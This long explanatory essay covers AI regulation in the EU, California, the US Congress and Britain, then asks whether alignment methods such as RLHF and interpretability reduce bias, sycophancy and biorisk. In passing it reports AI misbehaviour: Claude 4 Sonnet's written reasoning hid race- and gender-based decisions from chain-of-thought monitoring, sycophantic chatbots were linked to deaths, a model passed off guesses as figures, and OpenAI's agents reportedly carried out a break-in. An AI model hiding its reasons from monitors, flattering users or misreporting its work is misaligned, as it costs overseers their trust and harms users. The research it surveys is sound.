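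The Omnibus also strengthened some protections against current harms. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as ordinary image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Companies use similar measures to block requests for help with biological weapons, so the ban gives them another reason to build such measures well.

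Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists two more relevant changes. One concerns bias tests, which may require sensitive personal data such as ethnicity. The Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, and the Omnibus extends the permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI.

The other change extends the AI Office's supervision to many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and to AI in the largest online platforms. A single office can therefore investigate both a model's catastrophic risks and the harm that a chatbot built on it does today. The two jobs could compete for its staff. The preamble directs the Commission to provide enough permanent experts but doesn't specify how many.

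### California: modest bills pass and demanding ones fail

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His office pointed out that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes and digital copies of actors.

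Newsom worried that SB 1047 would burden the state's AI companies. He also argued, as Swoboda and colleagues recount, that a bill about the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. He used the dangers of more ordinary AI to argue against a law on catastrophic harm, which is the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. This argument may not have been decisive, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill.

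The two kinds of bill shared at least one important supporter, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which campaigned for the laws on digital copies of performers and urged Newsom to sign SB 1047.

Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks. On the same day he vetoed two stronger bills on current harms. AB 1064 would have restricted the chatbots that companies may offer to children, and SB 7 would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers.

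Newsom's decisions in 2024 and 2025 seem to have depended more on how demanding a bill was than on which kind of harm it addressed. In 2024 he vetoed a demanding bill on catastrophe, and in 2025 he vetoed demanding bills on current harms. The bills he signed in both years were mostly narrower or cheaper to comply with, whichever kind of harm they addressed. A critic might still see a trade in 2025, because a law on catastrophe went through while two bills for children and workers failed. A shortage of legislative time can't explain that outcome, since the legislature had passed all four bills. A shortage of political capital could, if a governor is willing to sign only a few rules a year that technology companies dislike, but how demanding the bills were is a simpler explanation.

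### The Senate vote of July 2025

President Biden addressed both kinds of harm in one executive order in October 2023. It made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, and also covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, praised its breadth. President Trump revoked the entire order, including the provisions on both kinds of harm, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

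Four months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It would have stopped states from enforcing many of their deepfake rules and any rules on catastrophic risk. The first Senate version would have required states to comply to get additional federal broadband money. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states objected. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed the moratorium (CalMatters, 2025).

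Most opponents of the moratorium talked about current harms. A Republican state lawmaker quoted in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* thought first of a child protection law the state had just passed, which the moratorium would undo. Artists and record companies feared losing protection against voice clones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*.

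Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to meet these objections with a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and added protection for child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of artists' voices (PBS, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). But a state law would survive only if it placed no "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. A coalition of more than 130 organisations replied that many of these laws burden AI systems by design, because states wrote them to address problems those systems had created. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes the coalition's statement and objections from the Writers Guild of America East, dockworkers and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

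Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles.

AI safety campaigners also opposed the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that also campaigns for oversight of the most advanced models, helped organise the coalition of 130 groups and another of 260 state legislators, according to its own account (MacKenzie, *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*). The group's president, Brad Carson, attributed the victory to the threat the moratorium posed to laws on children, artists and consumers, and did not mention catastrophe.

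The allies did not have to agree on much. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, criticizes Blackburn for focusing on "the wrong threats", such as child safety, but calls her "right on the money" about the moratorium. This is close to the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had recommended, in which people support a measure for different reasons.

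The coalition was weaker than the 99–1 margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once his deal had collapsed. He said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. If he was right, her objections about children, creators and conservatives were decisive. Safety advocates did some of the organising but gained a great deal from the result. Concern about current harms had helped keep states free to legislate on severe ones, and California enacted SB 53 three months later. New York and Illinois also passed laws on the most powerful models.

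### Pre-emption since the vote

Attempts at pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, soon resumed, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Neither the order nor the framework was a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no power to cancel state laws by himself.

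On 4 June Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in the House. It would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, but not state rules on how people use them. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

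*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) names two California laws that the draft would have affected, according to Trahan's office: AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942, which covers watermarks for AI-generated content and would have lost some of its provisions. In return, the draft offered federal rules on severe risks from the largest models. Newsom had signed both California laws in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

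This is the closest American example of displacement, since artists and people worried about deepfakes would have lost legal protections in a package that addressed catastrophic risk. But it would also have overridden the state laws on that risk. And the main demand for pre-emption came from technology companies that wanted a single national rulebook, not from people who feared extinction.

In July Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. The Los Angeles Times' *This California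 Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) discusses the bill together with the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which had just become news. The break-in may have improved the bill's prospects, but it cannot have prompted the main ideas, because the June draft came before it.

Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill to preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte and wants disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. Congress had not passed a pre-emption law by early December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, covers a debate that month in which none of the three panellists expected a comprehensive AI law within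 a year.

Bills on current harms got further in Congress than bills on severe risk. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026. In August a Senate committee approved several bills for children, including one on chatbots and one on the privacy of young people who use AI, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*. In July members of Congress introduced bills to test the most powerful models before release and to make sure developers could shut them down, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By mid-September the FRONTIER Act had not yet had a hearing.

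Even if Congress has little time for AI, it has not put catastrophic risks ahead of current harms. The House package on children ran into trouble in the Senate for an unrelated reason. The House had removed a clause requiring platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, and the Senate sponsors refused to accept the package without it.

Some politicians want to divide the work between the federal government and the states. In November, the National Governors Association called for the federal government to oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. At the December debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed a similar split in which states would handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud,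 and Congress would handle catastrophic risk.

Such a division would reduce competition for lawmakers' time, because different legislatures would deal with the two kinds of harm. It would also leave severe risks to Congress, which has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law. Fiefia himself plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

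### Britain: an institute drops bias but keeps fraud and child abuse

The British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, but thought existing international and domestic processes could address them better. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute to examine dangers ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

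On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI.

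The institute dropped bias from its remit but kept weapons and cyberattacks, which makes this the most explicit case of narrowing. It also kept fraud and images of child abuse, and criminals already use AI for both, so the government did not divide present harms from future ones.

Other events could explain the change. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and wanted AI to produce economic growth. Three days before the renaming, Britain and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation. A government that wanted good relations with Washington and the AI industry had its own reasons to drop both "safety" and "bias".

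The UK's Labour government put forward legislation on a current harm first. It had promised in July 2024 to set requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had introduced no such bill by the time the AI Safety Institute was renamed in February 2025. Later that month it introduced a crime bill that included a new offence of possessing AI tools designed to generate images of child abuse.

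### Why discrimination lost ground

The European postponement, the code of practice and the new British mandate weakened work on discrimination. Over the same period, the EU, California and Britain acted to protect children or victims of sexual images. This pattern does not fit a general loss of attention to current harms.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not catastrophe. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast quotes EPIC's complaint that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Opposition from industry and a hostile federal government was apparently enough to weaken a law against bias, without extinction warnings playing a part.

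Discrimination also divides the American parties more than child safety does. In his December 2025 order, Trump criticised Colorado's law by name and claimed that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false answers. Blackburn, a Republican, could fight for children and musicians without that conflict with her party.

The warnings may still have contributed indirectly. An official who has heard about engineered pandemics for two years may find it easier to treat biased software as minor when a company or an ally asks the government to stop working on it. The British announcement fits this reading, because it contrasted bias with the most serious risks. But it would also make sense if the government was looking for a respectable way to drop an awkward subject.

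## Technical tests of alignment methods on harms that AI causes now

Legal changes can reduce harms such as discrimination, but companies can also reduce them by changing their models. Some methods for doing this began as research on how to control future systems. If those methods reduce bias, abuse or false statements today, part of the money spent on AI safety already helps the people the critics want to protect.

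### How much safety research is about present systems

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train an image classifier when some of the training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", such as agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in this group.

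These proportions partly reflect how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. Their search terms included every word beginning with "robust", which favours papers about noisy data. They left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, and stopped searching on 1 November 2023.

The review still shows that much published safety research is about existing systems. But its eight types don't include discrimination, fraud or lost work, which are among the harms the critics list. For example, a classifier that handles mislabelled photographs well is more reliable, but it may still work worse for some groups of people.

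### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known alignment method in commercial products is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful when people can recognise a good answer but can't write down a rule for producing one. It has three steps:

1. A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
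3. Developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

In the usual version of step 2, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores two points higher than B, the predicted probability is 88%. Once trained, the model can score millions of answers that no person has read.

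In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human comparisons. They considered it safety work, because a badly specified goal could lead a capable system to do something nobody wanted. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained with almost the same method.

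On tasks that relied on a supplied text, such as summarising it, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

The results on toxicity and bias were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, presumably because it was better at following instructions. It did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias. RLHF reduced false statements, but at first it did little about bias, the harm that critics such as the Algorithmic Justice League care about most.

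It is also unclear how much credit AI safety deserves for the gains, because companies wanted chatbots that people would pay for and might have developed something like RLHF anyway. RLHF also helped make chatbots popular by making them pleasant to use. A model that makes things up half as often could still do more total harm if ten times as many people rely on it.

### Safety scores that track general ability

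Richard Ren and colleagues raised a related doubt in 2024. This criticism came from inside the field, since several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction. They gave many language models ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into a single capability score. Then they checked how closely that score correlated with the models' results on safety tests.

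More capable models did better on many safety tests. Scores on TruthfulQA and on ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, had a correlation of roughly 80% with capability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present an improvement in general ability as progress on safety.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine benefits from a true answer, whether it results from research on truthfulness or from a larger model. But the dispute over resources is about how much good additional funding does. If truthfulness improves whenever companies build larger models, a foundation that pays for research on truthfulness may add little, and its money might have done more good elsewhere.

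This objection weakens the InstructGPT results less than it seems to, because Ouyang and colleagues could compare models of the same size. Scores on most bias tests also had a low correlation with capability, which suggests that bias won't go away just because models become more capable. On this evidence, working directly on bias is more valuable than another general effort to make models truthful.

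### Prejudice that preference training hides

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that a language model can pass a direct test for racism and still be prejudiced. They gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what the speaker was like. The prompts did not mention race. The models associated speakers of African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched them with less prestigious jobs. When asked explicitly about African Americans, the models gave much more positive associations.

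In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who spoke African American English and 62.1% of those who spoke standard English. In murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of the African American English speakers to death, compared with 22.8% of the standard English speakers.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5's open stereotypes about African Americans were far more favourable, but its covert prejudice against the dialect had not clearly changed. This widened the gap between what the model said about race and how it judged people. The two models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback, but it does show that the feedback was not enough to remove the prejudice.

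This may be because a person comparing two answers will reject one that insults Black people, but will rarely see a pair in which the only sign of race is a verb form. The reward model would then have few examples from which to learn that dialect should not matter.

A 2025 study of seven German dialects by Minh Duc Bui, Hofmann and others found a similar prejudice. All of the models they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and the bias carried over into the models' decisions. In this study, though, the bias was stronger when the prompt explicitly described someone as a dialect speaker. Developers may have trained their models to avoid open prejudice about race without giving much thought to German dialect speakers.

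### Reducing hiring bias from inside a model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is another way to address prejudice that doesn't show in the model's words. Many safety researchers work on it to detect systems that deceive their supervisors. Roytburg and Miller point out that it overlaps with what ethics researchers call transparency, since researchers in both fields are trying to make opaque systems easier to understand.

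In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied interpretability to hiring. They asked language models to screen real IT résumés, changing the names to suggest that an applicant was Black or White, male or female. In a simple test, a prompt telling the models not to discriminate kept racial gaps in interview rates below 2% in the four open models. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% appeared despite the same warnings. The models consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

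To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They found the direction in which the average activations differed between texts about Black people and texts about White people. As a model processed a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two averages along that direction. If the averages were 3 and 1, every applicant would get a 2. The new activation is v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where v is the original, u is the direction and b is the midpoint. They made the same kind of edit for gender.

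The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1% in most settings and less than 2.5% in all of them. It also worked when names were removed and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though Karvonen and Marks had not used colleges to find the direction. After the edit, two of the four models scored less than half a percentage point lower on a general knowledge test, and the other two scored 1.1 and 3.7 points lower.

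This is the clearest measured example of a safety technique reducing a current harm, and safety money helped pay for the work. Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that the critics accuse of drawing attention to extinction, and Marks works at Anthropic. But the study was a laboratory test that covered only two racial groups and two genders and lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps of 6–9% in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they tested the edit only on open models, whose internal workings outsiders can change.

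The bias also seems to run opposite to the one Hofmann found, in which models judged speakers of African American English more harshly. The two results may be compatible, because a name or a historically Black college is a fairly recognisable sign of race, and developers have trained models to be careful about race. Applying the edit to Hofmann's pairs of texts would be a useful next test. If the direction found from names also represents dialect, interpretability could help address a prejudice that preference training has missed.

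### What safety evaluation has learned from fairness audits

Research on discrimination also helped safety research, because Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment used one of its methods to test a safety technique. In 2003 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent employers fictitious résumés that differed in the applicant's name. Because the résumés were otherwise comparable, a gap in callbacks was evidence of discrimination even though no employer admitted to it.

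Chain-of-thought monitoring is a safety technique in which a person or another model reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of bad behaviour. Safety researchers hope it will reveal when an advanced system is planning something harmful. Karvonen and Marks tested it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose decisions they already knew to be biased. They found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning for these decisions never mentioned either as a factor.

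Monitoring may work better on harder tasks, where a model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, than on résumé screening, where it can easily make up a plausible reason for a rejection afterwards. Still, without the paired résumés, a safety team reading the model's explanations would have had no reason to suspect the model.

Fairness research also changed how companies report on their most advanced models. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that report how well a model works for different groups of people. Mitchell and Gebru later co-authored "Stochastic Parrots". OpenAI credited model cards as an inspiration for the longer "system card" it published with GPT-4 in 2023, which covered both bias and whether the model could help someone make weapons or could copy itself to other computers.

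### Sycophancy, from laboratory finding to public harm

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Alignment researchers were studying it by 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models repeated users' political and philosophical opinions back to them. It worried these researchers partly because future systems might do it too, and people can't supervise a powerful model that tells them whatever they hope is true.

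Sycophancy became a public problem on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT every week at 500 million.

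OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder reports that some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but that OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement. Tests for sycophancy had been public for more than two years and could have protected users, but OpenAI had not made them part of its decision to release the model.

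*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) lists more serious cases that people have linked to sycophancy: delusions that a chatbot reinforced, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. Some of these cases led to lawsuits against OpenAI. A lawsuit does not establish that sycophancy caused a death, and experiments on ordinary users can only measure milder effects.

The best of those experiments are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and they ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these experiments in detail. Each of 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own life with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic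 chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiment measured these intentions straight after the conversation, so it does not show how many people went on to apologise.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Most researchers blamed RLHF for sycophancy. If the people who compare answers like to be agreed with, the reward model will learn to reward agreement, and the language model will learn to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, then rescales the probabilities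 to add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and answers that agree with it score one point higher than answers that correct it. If the original model agrees half the time and β is 1, the trained model will agree 73% of the time. But if the original model reliably gets the fact right and agrees only 1% of the time, training will raise that to just 2.7%.

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models favour agreement. For each prompt that contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On about 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Selecting the highest-scoring answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. RLHF can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

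Yang and colleagues doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they would be after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

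This does not fully rule out human preferences as a cause. Many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so the small models may have learned to please people from those answers.

"Sycophancy" may also be more than one behaviour, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They studied 13 versions of models from five families. Models with only pretraining already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave it more weight when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often.

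That last result seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that pretrained models gave in to objections on 59–78% of questions, more than the same models did after fine-tuning. But the tests differed. Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated to arguments and citations, which give a model some reason to change its answer. The two studies also used different questions and mostly different models, so it is too early to attribute the behavior to a single stage of training.

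### Remedies and their limits

The uncertainty matters because a remedy aimed at the wrong stage may leave most of the problem in place. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model that stops RLHF from making sycophancy worse. They have not yet tested it in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained to maximize the reward might learn to flatter users in ways the detector misses. Even a perfect penalty would only stop the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before RLHF, when it was already quite sycophantic if Yang and colleagues are right.

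Yang and colleagues also tried an interpretability method similar to the one used on hiring bias. They found a direction in the models' activations associated with sycophancy and pushed the activations the other way. On 20 test prompts, average sycophancy scores fell from 23 to 17, from 27 to 16 and from 22 to 16 on a 100-point scale, while the answers stayed about as coherent. With so few prompts, only the second fall is clearly distinguishable from chance. They would prefer developers to choose better training data from the start, but they have not tested this.

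A company may also have a commercial reason not to use a remedy that works. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who judges a new model by its users' ratings could therefore mistake a reduction in sycophancy for a decline in quality.

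## Pandemics and the contribution of alignment work

Bias and sycophancy are faults in AI systems, so it is not surprising that research on controlling AI can reduce them. Pandemics are a harder test, because outbreaks happen without any help from AI. AI safety work might still lower the risk in three ways:

1. Safeguards can stop a model from helping someone cause an outbreak.
2. Alignment can make a capable model reliable enough for research on vaccines and treatments.
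3. Policy work on AI can create rules and institutions that also protect against pandemics.

Only the second is alignment in the strict sense. The first overlaps with it, because companies use some of the same methods to align models and to train them to refuse dangerous requests. But the first also includes filters and access limits, which don't change the model itself.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows how separate a model's alignment can be from the blocking of biology requests. It describes two versions of one model, released in September. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, blocks some biology requests that Claude Mythos 5.1 allows for vetted researchers. Both versions have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so the underlying model's alignment is the same in both.

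### What novices could do with a model's help

Safeguards against misuse are useful only to the extent that models would otherwise help people cause harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much LLMs help novices in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

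The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

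One more success in the first group would have made the two rates almost equal, so the trial is weak evidence that models make no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Forecasters had also expected higher success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 27% with models and 12% without.

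People who had the models made more partial progress and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On the assumptions of the analysis, there is an 85.5% probability that models help at all.

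Suppose 10% of novices could complete some task with the internet alone. The best estimate is that about 14% could do it with a model, but the interval runs from 7%, which would mean fewer people succeed with the model than without it, to 26%, which would more than double the number who succeed.

The value of safeguards varies just as widely. At the central estimate, a perfect safeguard that left novices with only the internet would prevent about 30% of the successes they would have had with a model. At the high end, it would prevent about 62%. At the low end, it would increase successes by about a third, because novices would no longer get the model's bad advice.

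These figures are for single tasks, and multiplying them together for a whole project would be a mistake. Three independent tasks at 1.42 each would give almost a threefold increase, but the researchers' estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

The models seem to have often given bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later studied the participants' transcripts and also found frequent errors, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

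### How developers assess newer models

The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that newer models could do. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it said that it was being cautious and could not be certain of this. The company concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and often made mistakes that only experts would catch.

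Outside reviewers agreed with that second conclusion in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong. But they objected that the conclusion depended heavily on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check.

OpenAI reached a similar position on its own new model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It placed Astra in its "High" category for biology, which covers models that could help novices create known threats, but not in the "Critical" category above it. Astra passed the company's threshold on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. On one of those three, it answered 63% of the questions correctly, against a threshold of 80%, and passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, reasoning that a model may refuse a question it could have answered. OpenAI adds that laboratory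 studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

These assessments are compatible with the trial. The models are newer, and the companies are deciding what they cannot rule out, which takes less evidence than showing that novices succeed. Written tests can also exaggerate how much models help in practice. On a difficult virology test, leading virologists averaged 22%, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times. Even on a test that involved no lab work, novices with models scored only about half as high as the latest models alone.

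Better safeguards on chatbots would also not cover specialised biological design tools. Enikos.gr's *New York Times* reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk fairly limited but thinks this could change as models built for biology improve. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most of these design tools are open-source and lack guardrails. A company can't withdraw a tool from people who have already downloaded it.

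### Reliable models in medical research

A vaccine researcher needs a model that identifies its guesses, but Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 often did not. It proposed optimistic plans, gave figures that proved to be guesses and overstated what a design could achieve. It readily revised its plans when users challenged it, but users who didn't know enough to do so tended to carry the errors forward. Anthropic thinks these faults may be worse in the version used for most of this testing, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

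Training a model to be honest about its uncertainty is alignment work, so alignment could speed up medicine here. It is hard to say by how much, because some of the errors might also disappear as models learn more biology.

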